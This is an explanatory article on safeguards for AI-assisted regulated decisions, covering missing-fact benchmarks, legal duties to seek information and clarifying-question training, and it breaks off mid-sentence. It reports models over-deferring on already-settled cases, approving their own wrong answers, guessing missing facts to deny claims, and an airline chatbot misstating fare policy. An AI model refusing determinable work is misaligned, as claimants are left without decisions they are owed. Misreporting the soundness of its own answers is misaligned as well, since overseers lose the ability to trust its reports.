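# Hard rules and required clarifying questions as safeguards in AI-assisted regulated decisions

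## Regulated decisions, model errors and the two safeguards

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help officials and professionals decide individual cases. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Colorado's labour department, where AI tools assist the staff who rule on unemployment claims, and a test in New Hampshire of an assistant that gathers fuller information when a claim opens. Such rulings are regulated decisions: decisions about a person or firm for which law, regulation or a binding professional standard sets the criteria or procedure.

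In Colorado, a worker fired for misconduct may lose unemployment benefits, but only if the conduct meets a statutory definition. Whether it does depends on how serious the conduct was, whether the worker intended it and what the employer's policies were. A file that records only "fired for misconduct" is therefore not enough to decide the claim.

A medical example is the CHADS2 score, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as giving one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode). A total of two or more means high risk.

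Insurance exclusions tend to have exceptions, which may have exceptions of their own. A policy on building works might exclude the cost of a defective component, restore cover if the defect damages other parts of the building, and withdraw it again if the builder knew of the defect. Because such an exclusion is a contract term rather than law, a decision under it is regulated only to the extent that claims-handling rules bind the insurer.

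### Three ways for a model to go wrong

A model may assume a fact that nobody has stated. Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions on Colorado unemployment law using the state's training materials, and in 56% of them they deliberately left out facts needed for the decision. They gave the questions, along with the statutes and official guidance, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, all from before mid-2026. The four systems were right on 84% to 90% of the complete cases. On the incomplete cases, where the right answer was that no decision was yet possible, they averaged 15%, and the best, GPT 5.2, reached 30%. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

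The prompt in that test probably made the problem worse, since it asked for a "clear determination" and did not offer "inconclusive" as an answer. Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 short patient descriptions for 16 clinical scoring systems and asked eight models to choose between "met", "not met" and "unable to determine". They tested each model only on scores that it could explain correctly. Where the missing items could still change the result, the models chose "unable to determine" in only 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases under the plainest prompt. A physician sorted 125 of the errors that models made when told to reason step by step. In 102 of them, the model had filled the gap with a plausible value and scored the patient as if the value were known. Models therefore fill gaps even when the prompt does not push for an answer, though both test sets consist of constructed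 cases.

In the second kind of error, the model has all the facts it needs but misapplies the rule. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) studied rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Under the insurance policy above, a model would make this error if it read that the defect had cracked a neighbouring wall and that the builder knew nothing of the defect, but still denied the claim because the component was defective. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the full text of an invented statute for certifying spacecraft and answered 61 of 68 scenarios correctly. In each of the seven failures, it rejected an applicant who qualified. The problem seems fairly specific to nested exceptions, since frontier models made no mistakes on 43 scenarios with several alternative routes to eligibility but no stacked exceptions. Simpson and colleagues write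 for Aethis, which is deploying the rule-based product that the paper compares with the models, so the company has a commercial interest in the result.

The third error is inconsistency. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same file can produce different answers on different runs. The provider can also change the model without changing its name. Simpson and colleagues ran the spacecraft scenarios again in April 2026 and found that Opus 4.6's error rate had fallen from 10% to 1.5%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because in March they had repeated each of the seven failed scenarios ten times and got no correct answers in 70 attempts. Those failures also show that a consistent answer isn't evidence of a correct one. The model happened to improve, but an agency that had approved it on its March figures would have been using a different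 version by April without being told.

### The ask-first rule and the rule engine

Both safeguards depend on hard rules, which are fixed conditions that the system enforces the same way in every case and that the model's judgement cannot override.

An ask-first rule requires the system to obtain specified facts, if they are missing, before it gives a decision. For the Colorado claim, these would include the severity of the conduct, the worker's intent and the employer's policy. The rule is meant to prevent the first error, assuming a fact. It doesn't prevent the second, because a model can collect every required fact and still misapply the law. If the rule appears only in the model's instructions, the model may fail to follow it. It becomes a hard rule when the surrounding software withholds the decision until the system has the required facts.

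A rule engine is deterministic code that applies encoded rules to structured facts. For CHADS2, it would be a few lines that add up the points and compare the total with two. A statute needs much more code, and somebody first has to translate the written rule into code or logic, a step called formalization. The engine is meant to prevent misapplication and inconsistency. It works through nested exceptions in the order the programmer encoded them, and the same facts give the same result on every run until a person changes the rules. This consistency doesn't extend to how the facts are gathered. If a language model extracts them from documents, it can still interpret the same letter differently on different days.

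Moving the rules into code also does not solve the problem of missing facts. Michigan's automated unemployment system, which did not use a modern language model, falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud in 2015, and many of them lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered. Afane and colleagues attribute this to a design that could not detect when information was insufficient. A rule engine therefore needs to allow empty inputs. The usual remedy is three-valued extraction, which records each fact as present, absent or unknown, so that an unstated fact is never treated as "no".

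### When a missing fact matters

Requiring every fact in every case would be simple but often pointless, because a missing fact may not affect the decision. Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation has had a stroke and nobody has recorded her blood pressure. The stroke alone gives her two points, which puts her at high risk whatever her blood pressure is. Now take a man of 78 with no earlier stroke, heart failure or diabetes, whose blood pressure is also missing. His total is one if his blood pressure is normal and two if it is high, so the decision depends on the missing reading. If he were 60, his total would be zero or one, which is below the threshold either way.

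The woman's case and the 60-year-old's are determinable because every possible value of the missing facts leads to the same decision. A man of 78 may well have high blood pressure, but his case is not determinable, because the decision would be different if he did not. Watanabe and colleagues trace most of the models' errors to assuming the probable value and never trying the other one. For a points score, the check takes little more than calculating the lowest and highest totals still possible, which code can do.

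Premature decisions and over-deferral are opposite errors. A decision is premature if missing facts could still change it, such as telling the 78-year-old man that he is at high risk. Over-deferral means withholding a decision, or asking for more information, when the known facts already settle it, such as sending the woman for a blood pressure reading before calling her high-risk. Premature decisions can deny people money they are owed or leave an agency to recover overpayments. Over-deferral causes delays and unnecessary tests, and a claimant without income may experience a delay much like a denial.

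Measures against premature decisions tend to produce unnecessary abstention, and vice versa. When Afane and colleagues told GPT 5.2 to answer "inconclusive" if critical facts were missing, its accuracy on incomplete cases rose from 30% to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Watanabe and colleagues found a similar pattern across models and prompts. Those that did better on undeterminable cases generally did worse on determinable ones, with a rank correlation of −0.45. They conclude that fewer premature judgements inevitably mean more unnecessary abstention, but their own results include an exception. When its prompt encouraged caution, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on the undeterminable cases and still got every determinable case right. The correlation is moderate, and each group has only about 30 cases per model, so exceptions are possible. Still, it seems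 fair to say that a test which counts only premature decisions will give a high score to a system that refuses to decide anything.

### Programs that asked

Software that asks for a missing fact before deciding a case has existed for about fifty years. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers built expert systems, which stored specialist knowledge as a large collection of if-then rules and used a general-purpose program to apply them.

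MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe explains how it chose its questions. Each consultation began with a single top-level rule, whose first condition was that the patient had an organism requiring therapy. To test that condition, the program looked for rules that could establish it, then for rules that could establish those rules' conditions, and so on until it reached a fact that no rule could supply, such as the part of the body a culture came from. It then asked the physician. The exception was laboratory results, which MYCIN requested at once and tried to infer only if the physician did not have them. Apart from a few standard opening questions, it asked for a fact only when a rule needed it, and once a rule's first condition failed, it skipped the questions that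 the rest of the rule would have raised.

The British Nationality Act program worked backwards in much the same way. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated most of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In their sample dialogue, a user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts the user to say when Peter was born, whether he was born in the United Kingdom and who his father was, and then moves on to the father's own status. It then confirms that Peter is a citizen, cites the section of the Act that makes him one, and can show each step of the deduction on request. For vague conditions, the team proposed qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character", and left the judgement to a person.

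Afane and colleagues credit the early legal systems with deferring when a required fact was unavailable. That is broadly right, but the record is mixed. If a physician answered MYCIN's question with "unknown", the program ignored the rule that needed the fact and carried on with the others, so it could still give advice. The nationality program in many places treated whatever it could not prove as false, which shows that code can assume facts as well as a language model can. This is often reasonable for exceptions, which can be presumed not to apply unless something shows that they do, but it caused a serious error for abandoned babies. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. The simplest encoding treated unknown parents as parents who did not qualify, so the baby lost the citizenship that the Act meant to give.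 Sergot and colleagues noticed the problem and worked around it, partly by asking the user more questions.

Expert systems also had a reputation for failing on problems that their builders had not foreseen and for taking a great deal of labour to build (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, *CYC*, 1985). Much of that labour went into getting knowledge out of specialists. MYCIN's rules, which came from collaborating experts, grew in number from 200 in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978. Statutes were easier to encode, up to a point, because their rules were already on paper. One student, Fariba Sadri, encoded about 50 of the Nationality Act's 73 pages in two months without legal help.

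The difficulty came when the rules had to be revised. Late in the work, the team reached a section under which a child can become legitimate when its parents marry, so whether someone counted as a parent under the Act could depend on the date. They had to change every rule that mentioned parents. The team reported that once there were hundreds of rules, it was largely a matter of luck whether a small change would be easy. The Act was a favourable case because it was new, free of court decisions and fairly self-contained, and the team tried the program on only a limited number of people, real and hypothetical. Leith, a critic of the approach since the early 1980s, later called all of it a failure in *The rise and fall of the legal expert system*.

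Language models can interpret ordinary prose, which the older programs never did reliably. Shortliffe gives the example of a physician who, when asked for a diagnosis, types "a meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin". MYCIN could not be relied on to recognise this as meningitis, so its designers had it ask a yes-or-no question about meningitis instead. A current model can easily interpret that sentence, the claimant's letter and the employer's reply, and it can produce an answer without anyone first encoding the law.

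Without a birth date, the nationality program could not test its next condition, so it had to ask for the date or do whatever its programmers had specified for an unknown. A language model has no such forced stop, because it continues whatever text it has received, and a fluent ruling can be a likely continuation whether or not the birth date is in the file.

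## Legal duties to obtain missing facts before deciding

An institution that uses a language model to help decide cases often has a legal duty to obtain missing facts before deciding. Many ask-first rules copy such a duty. The duties differ in what triggers them and in what happens when nobody answers, and software that enforces one must handle both correctly.

### Credit applications

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs how lenders handle incomplete applications. If a woman applies for a car loan and leaves out her income, the lender has 30 days to either act on the application as it stands or send her a written notice, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The notice must specify the missing information, give her a reasonable period to supply it, and warn her that the lender will otherwise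 drop the application. If she answers in time, the lender must decide and tell her the result. If she doesn't, the lender has no further obligation to her under this section, and if she answers late, it may require her to apply again.

This is weaker than an ask-first rule, because acting on the application can mean refusing it. Under the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, a lender without enough data to decide may deny the loan and give incompleteness as the reason. It may not give that reason if it had enough data despite the gap. If the lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, and the woman's file shows a bankruptcy, her income makes no difference and the lender has to give the bankruptcy as its reason. Regulation B therefore already separates determinable cases from the rest, though it permits rather than requires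 a decision in determinable cases.

Lenders must also show reasonable diligence in completing a file. The commentary's examples are promptly ordering the credit report and contacting the applicant for any information the lender needs, such as a telephone number to verify her job.

These provisions remain current after the Bureau's amendments to Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists changes concerning discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The amended commentary keeps the text on incomplete applications.

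### Investment advice

The EU rule for investment advisers is closer to a hard stop. It applies whenever a firm recommends an investment or manages a client's portfolio. Article 54 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), which supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires the firm to learn enough to judge whether the transaction fits the client's objectives and tolerance for risk, whether the client could bear the losses, and whether the client has the experience to understand the risks. This information includes, where relevant, the client's income, assets, regular commitments and how long the client wants to hold the investment.

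If the firm does not obtain the required information, it must not recommend anything. Guidance from October 2016, republished by Better Regulation, applies this rule to a client who is unwilling to fully disclose their finances. The firm cannot rely instead on a cautious guess about a typical client.

The same regulation allows some assumptions. A firm may assume that a professional client has the knowledge and experience needed for the products for which it classifies them as professional. Software that records this fact as unknown and keeps asking for it would be stricter than the law. Firms may also rely on what clients tell them, unless they know, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly outdated, inaccurate or incomplete. Software that treats every completed form as reliable would therefore be too lenient.

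For some services without advice, the firm must assess whether the client understands the product. If the client gives too little information for this assessment, the regulation provides for a warning rather than a refusal. The client may then ask to proceed, and the firm may agree. The firm must record the warning, the request and its response. A system that applied the advice rule to these services would block transactions that the law allows.

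The list of required facts is also about to change. Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 1* (2026) describes a reform under which advisers will no longer have to assess a client's investment knowledge when they recommend diversified, simple and cost-efficient products. The Council of the EU endorsed the final text in June 2026, and Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) gave September as the indicative date for Parliament's vote. Most of the new rules apply only 30 months after publication, according to CMS's *EU Retail Investment Strategy*. On that timetable, the current test would apply until about March 2029. Software that still used the old list after that would ask some clients for facts that are no longer required.

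### Tax returns and benefit claims

US Treasury regulations let paid tax preparers rely in good faith on what a client says, but require them to make reasonable inquiries if the information appears incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete. A check for blank fields would therefore miss some of the cases in which a preparer must ask questions. For certain benefits, including the earned income credit for low-paid workers, the preparer must also record the questions and answers at the time.

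In one example from those regulations, a 22-year-old woman answers every question on the preparer's questionnaire and reports two sons, aged 10 and 11. The preparer must still ask about her relationship to the boys, because her age makes it doubtful that they are her sons. If she doesn't answer, the preparer risks a penalty for claiming the credit. To reproduce this duty, software needs conditions that compare answers with one another, in addition to a list of required facts.

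Benefit agencies often have to look for the facts themselves. The federal standard for state unemployment agencies, including Colorado's, requires them to take the initiative in finding the information they need for a claim and bars them from passing that responsibility to the worker or the employer. If the file contains only "fired for misconduct," the agency therefore has to gather more facts before it rules.

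Social Security disability claims follow a more exact procedure. The agency must make every reasonable effort to obtain the claimant's medical records, normally for at least the 12 months before the application. That means sending the doctor or hospital one request and, if no records arrive, following up once between 10 and 20 days later. The doctor or hospital then has at least 10 more days to reply. If the claimant fails to provide evidence that the agency needs and has requested, the agency decides based on the evidence it has.

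An unanswered request for information can therefore end an application, bar a recommendation or lead to a decision based on incomplete information. An instruction such as "ask if anything is missing" does not cover these outcomes, so the designer has to specify how long the system waits for an answer and what it does if none arrives.

### Requirements on the software

Other rules concern the decision and how the institution explains it. When a US lender refuses credit, it must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot just say that she failed its internal standards or that her score was too low. The reasons it gives must be the factors it actually considered.

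The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* also covers systems that combine a score with human judgement, which resemble systems that pair a rule engine with a language model. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons given for the refusal must come from the score. If she passes that stage and a person then refuses her, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band and a person refuses her, the reasons must come from both.

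A rule engine fits this scheme fairly well because it can record which condition failed. A language model fits less clearly. The commentary treats systems outside its criteria for statistically sound credit scoring as "judgmental", and requires the reasons given under such systems to reflect what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. It isn't obvious how that applies when no person reviewed the file. The lender also needs to know that the reason a model gives was the actual basis for the decision, since a model can always write a plausible one afterwards.

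The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that not understanding their own system was no defence. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations of a model only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check that the explanations are accurate.

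The Bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with 66 other documents. The withdrawal notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), cited a general policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, and raised no specific objection to the circular. Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons because the Act and the regulation require it. But the withdrawal removed the Bureau's official statement that opaque software does not excuse lenders from this duty, and the Bureau announced in the same notice that it would reduce enforcement.

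In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An institution may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 still applies if a rule engine makes the decision instead of a model, because ordinary code is automated processing too.

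Having a person make the final decision may not take a firm outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could use the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision.

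The first question for medical software is whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device. Federal law exempts some software that supports health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis of a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA issued revised guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A CHADS2 tool that lists each item with its points, and marks blood pressure as unknown, gives a physician more to review than one that prints only "high risk". The exemption does not cover tools that advise patients directly.

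The EU's AI Act will add duties on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A provider that considers a listed system not high-risk must document that assessment before putting the system on the market, and must register the system, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*.

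These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law in force since July 27, 2026 delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### What the designer still has to decide

Few of these texts define when a file is complete. Under Regulation B, an application is complete when the lender has everything it regularly obtains and considers for that type of credit, as a compliance post by NAFCU, a credit union association, explains. This definition is close to circular. The EU adviser needs a "reasonable basis", and the tax preparer must notice what "appears" incomplete. The institution has to turn such phrases into a list of required facts, and that list largely determines how often the system decides too early and how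 often it defers unnecessarily.

Asking for more information can also create legal risk. The GDPR limits institutions to personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose, and Regulation B restricts questions about characteristics such as race and religion. The CFPB's commentary gives, as an example of unlawful discrimination, a lender that requires more documents from a minority applicant than from a similar non-minority applicant. Letting a model choose its own follow-up questions therefore calls for caution, because it might ask some applicants for more than others with the same gap in their files. Fixed conditions for when to ask make such differences easier to prevent and detect, though a badly chosen condition can still burden one group more.

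Record-keeping rules also leave a gap. If a lender enters items from a written application into a computer system that decides mechanically, the commentary allows the lender to keep only those items. This is less safe if a language model enters them. If the model misread a payslip, the record would show a correct calculation based on the wrong income, with no document to reveal the error. A careful designer would keep the original even where the rule does not require it.

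The institution also remains responsible for what its software tells people. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this argument.

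In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose rule engine is correct but whose chatbot gives a claimant a different answer.

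*Moffatt* is a small-claims ruling about a fare, and it does not bind other courts. It also depended on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, so a company with evidence of careful testing might have had a better defence. Financial regulation is more direct: under Article 54, the investment firm is responsible for the suitability assessment, and using an electronic system does not reduce that responsibility. In its first statement on AI, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2024), said that it expects firms to meet their MiFID II duties when they use AI. Reuters' *EU watchdog says banks must take full responsibility when using AI* (2024) quotes ESMA's statement that decisions remain the responsibility of the firm's management.

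Regulation B has a narrow exception for applications that reach a lender through a third party, such as a broker. If the third party sends a faulty notice, the lender is not liable as long as it supplied accurate information on time and maintains reasonable procedures to prevent such violations. A lender would have difficulty arguing that this exception covers its own chatbot.

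## Instructing a model to ask, and requiring an evidence checklist

The easiest way to add an ask-first rule is to write it into the prompt, for example by telling the model to say when it lacks the facts to decide. This is also the weakest form of the rule, because nothing outside the model enforces it. Its effect varies a lot between models, and a general request for caution works less well than one might hope.

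### Telling a model to defer

In their clinical test of February 2026, Watanabe and colleagues tried three prompts on the same patient descriptions. They asked only for a verdict in the first, and added an instruction to think step by step in the second. In the third, they kept that instruction, warned that mistakes could have "extreme negative impacts" and that the user would go to prison for them, and told the model to choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

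The right answer in each case follows from a short calculation. Take the lowest and highest totals that the patient could still have, $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, and the score's threshold, $T$. If the two totals are equal, the case is complete. If items are missing, the case is determinable when $S_{\min} \geq T$ or $S_{\max} < T$, and undeterminable when $S_{\min} < T \leq S_{\max}$. Adding up the published results for the eight models gives these rates of correct answers:

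| Prompt | Complete | Incomplete but determinable | Undeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 98% | 89% | 44% |
| Step by step | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Step by step, with warnings | 99% | 86% | 64% |

Even with the warnings, the models gave a premature decision in more than a third of the undeterminable cases. Results also varied widely between models, which the totals don't show. Compared with the step-by-step prompt, the warnings raised Llama 4 Maverick from 73% to 86% on undeterminable cases but lowered it from 81% to 62% on determinable ones. GPT-5.2 stayed at 57% on undeterminable cases, and DeepSeek-R1 got worse on both kinds.

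Watanabe and colleagues conclude that prompts like these change how readily a model abstains overall but don't help it identify the cases where it should. That seems mostly right for the warnings, which produced 20 more correct deferrals across the eight models and eight fewer correct answers on determinable cases. The gain was larger than the loss, so the models did discriminate a little. The step-by-step instruction increased both correct deferrals and correct answers in total.

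Part of the problem is that the third prompt's wording called for deferral only in cases of doubt, and the models often expressed none. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was correct. OpenAI's o3-pro approved all 32 of the answers it had given to undeterminable cases under the plainest prompt, although only 11 were right. GPT-4o approved all 30 of its answers, of which 17 were right. Keeping only the answers a model approved did not improve its results on undeterminable cases.

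One of Gemini 3 Pro's answers shows how this happens. The patient was a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis, which counts as severe on the score if at least three of eight criteria are met. Four results were normal and the other four were missing, so his total could be anything from zero to four. Gemini listed the missing results and correctly worked out that three of them would have to be abnormal to reach the threshold. That should have stopped it from answering, but it went with the likely outcome and answered "not met" because the known results were reassuring.

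GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with a newborn. The Apgar score rates five signs from zero to two, and a total of seven or more is normal. The baby scored seven on four signs, and the description left out the fifth, muscle tone, which could only add to the total. GPT-5.2 answered "unable to determine" because one sign was missing.

The physician sorted 125 step-by-step errors from 666 answers. (The paper's text gives the number of answers as 333, which doesn't match its table of case numbers.) In 81.6% of these errors, the model filled in a missing fact, as Gemini did. In another 14.4%, the model treated the gap as decisive, as GPT-5.2 did, and either abstained or chose the more serious category as a precaution.

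None of the three prompts included an instruction to work out the highest and lowest possible totals, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would follow one that exact. The cases may also be a harsher test than everyday notes, in which doctors often leave out normal findings and readers learn to take an omission as "no". Treating omissions as unknown is safer for a regulated decision, but a model trained on ordinary prose has probably learned to take them as "no" too.

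### Asking a useful question

When a model defers correctly, the file is still incomplete. To complete it, the model has to ask for the right fact, which earlier models did poorly without help.

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) simulated medical consultations between two programs. One played the patient and had the full medical record. The other played a doctor's assistant, which started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint and had to answer a multiple-choice exam question about the case. The study tested Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the assistant. When the prompt did not mention questions, the models never asked any. When it let them choose at each turn between asking and answering, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered immediately from the initial facts alone.

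The models were less accurate when they could gather more information, partly because they were bad at judging when they had enough. The extra material may also have distracted them, since results improved when the team removed irrelevant details and reformatted the conversation.

The team did better by separating the decision to stop asking questions from the answer. Before each turn, the model rated its confidence, and the program let it answer only if the rating passed a threshold. In the best versions, the model explained its rating, or the program averaged several ratings. This raised accuracy by 22.3%, though it remained 10.3% below what the models achieved with the whole record. The threshold is a kind of hard rule because the software enforces it, but it still depends on the model's rating of its own confidence. The way o3-pro and GPT-4o rated their own answers in the later clinical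 test suggests that such ratings are unreliable.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only whether a model can choose the right question to ask. Each problem lacks one necessary fact, and the model must pick a question from a list. An easy example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?", which doesn't say how many she had at the start. In the harder logic problems, the model gets a set of rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" and a few facts about Alice, and must find the one further fact that would settle a question about her. This is quite close to reading a statute in which one condition depends on another.

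The team tested two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and o1-preview), two from Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash Thinking) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced. They scored above 80% on the arithmetic problems and below 50% on the logic problems and on planning puzzles about stacking blocks. The logic and planning sets have about 40 facts to choose from on average, against three or four in the arithmetic, so the gap in scores partly reflects the longer lists. But models often failed to pick the right question even for problems they could solve when given every fact. In the planning puzzles, they also tended not to choose "not sure" when the researchers offered it.

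One way to solve such problems is to search backwards from the conclusion, as MYCIN did. Once somebody has encoded the rules, ordinary code can do this exactly, but a model working from prose has to do it internally. Real files are also harder than these problems because they may lack several facts at once. Li, Kim and Wang point out that a problem with several gaps eventually becomes a problem with one, so a model's accuracy on single gaps is an upper limit on its accuracy on several.

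### Training a model to ask

Models may ask so few questions because of how developers train them. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually show people pairs of replies and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. These people judge only the next reply, so a direct answer looks more helpful to them than a question whose benefit would come later, even if the answer rests on a guess.

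Herlihy, Neville and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They sampled 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their automatic classifier flagged more than 23% as missing something important. GPT-4 still answered most such requests directly.

The alternative is to score a question by how the conversation turns out. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) did this for ambiguous factual questions in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Suppose two people ask who won the football final, one meaning American football and the other soccer. The model drafts six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A second model plays each person in turn, replying to each clarifying question based on the answer that person expects, which it has been shown.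 The first model then gives each person a final answer.

The score of a clarifying question is the share of people who end up with the answer they expected. For $k$ people, with expected answers $y_i$ and final answers $\hat{y}_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where the bracketed term is one if the two answers match and zero otherwise. A direct answer gets a score in the same way, except that everyone receives the same answer. Naming the American football champion therefore scores one half. "Do you mean American football or soccer?" scores one, provided the model then answers both people correctly. A pointless question would leave the score at one half, and because ties go to the direct answer, the model learns not to bother. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

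For comparison, they trained the same models with a scoring system built from 3.8 million ordinary judgements of single replies. They measured results with F1, a score out of 100 that rises when a system gives the expected answers and falls when it gives others. On 1,960 test questions, looking ahead raised Llama 3's score from 30.9 to 36.5, Llama 2's from 28.3 to 32.8 and Gemma's from 29.5 to 33.9. Models that never asked clarifying questions scored between 21 and 25.

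These models asked a question every time. When Zhang and colleagues trained versions that could choose whether to ask, they did so in roughly 60% of cases and scored only 24 to 29. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It did somewhat better at answering directly when the question was clear and its own answer was correct. The method therefore improved the models' questions much more than their judgement of when to ask.

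Some of the gain may also come from hints, because the simulated person had seen the answer. Clarifying questions helped even with unambiguous requests, where Llama 3 went from 31.2 without asking to 42.9 with it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that asking helps a model recover the right answer in general, but hints could also explain it. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply can reveal a lot without stating the answer. Benefit claimants don't know the correct decision, so they can't give such hints.

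Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. Their reward for a reply $m_j$ at turn $j$ is the average outcome of the conversations that might follow:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $f$ is a simulated continuation, and $g$ is what the user wants to achieve. The outcome $R^*$ combines success at the task with another model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. If no further turns are simulated, the reward depends only on the conversation up to the immediate reply. In the researchers' coding example, a reward for helpfulness scored a complete but wrong program higher than a question about what the user needed. Simulating two or three further turns reversed the ranking.

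A small Llama model trained this way on coding tasks asked about ambiguous questions 53% of the time in a different test, up from 16%. But it directly answered only 72% of clear questions, down from 90%, so training can produce the same trade-off as prompting. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with the trained assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the untrained model and the work took 10.4% less time, although one participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

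Later work reports better decisions about when to ask. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes training a model on 25,000 synthetic conversations, rewarding both when it asked questions and what it asked. The paper reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's and about 5% higher than Claude Sonnet 4's.

*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a trained Qwen model chose correctly between asking and answering about 94% of the time. But a model that never asked would have scored about 81%, since the published rates imply that only about a fifth of the questions were ambiguous. On the ambiguous questions, the Qwen model chose correctly 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the training data. Its final answers were right only about 35% of the time overall, and 16% to 20% of the time on ambiguous questions. Most of the failures therefore came after the model had correctly chosen whether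 to ask.

Another project, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), deals with people who stop answering. The researchers reward the assistant for how much of the user's intention it has recovered by the end of the conversation. They compare several conversations that start from the same request, so the assistant gets little credit for details it could have guessed without asking. They train one version with a patient simulated user, who answers a fixed number of questions, and another with an impatient one, who may leave at any time. They expect the second version to learn to ask the most valuable question first. A benefits agency would also want that question asked first, since a claimant might answer one letter and ignore the next.

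None of these rewards depends on whether a missing fact could change a legal decision. The test tasks included trivia, coding and document writing, and a model that has learned to be a more engaging writing partner may still ask the wrong questions about a dismissal.

### SPEC, a checklist before the decision

An agency that buys access to a commercial model usually can't retrain it in this way, but it can control the steps the model follows. Afane and colleagues, working at Stanford with Colorado's labour department, took this approach in April 2026. Their system, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes a model list what the law requires and compare that list with the file before deciding.

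Let $R$ be the set of requirements in the statutes, official guidance and case law, and $F$ the facts in the file. The gap is the set of requirements that the facts do not satisfy:

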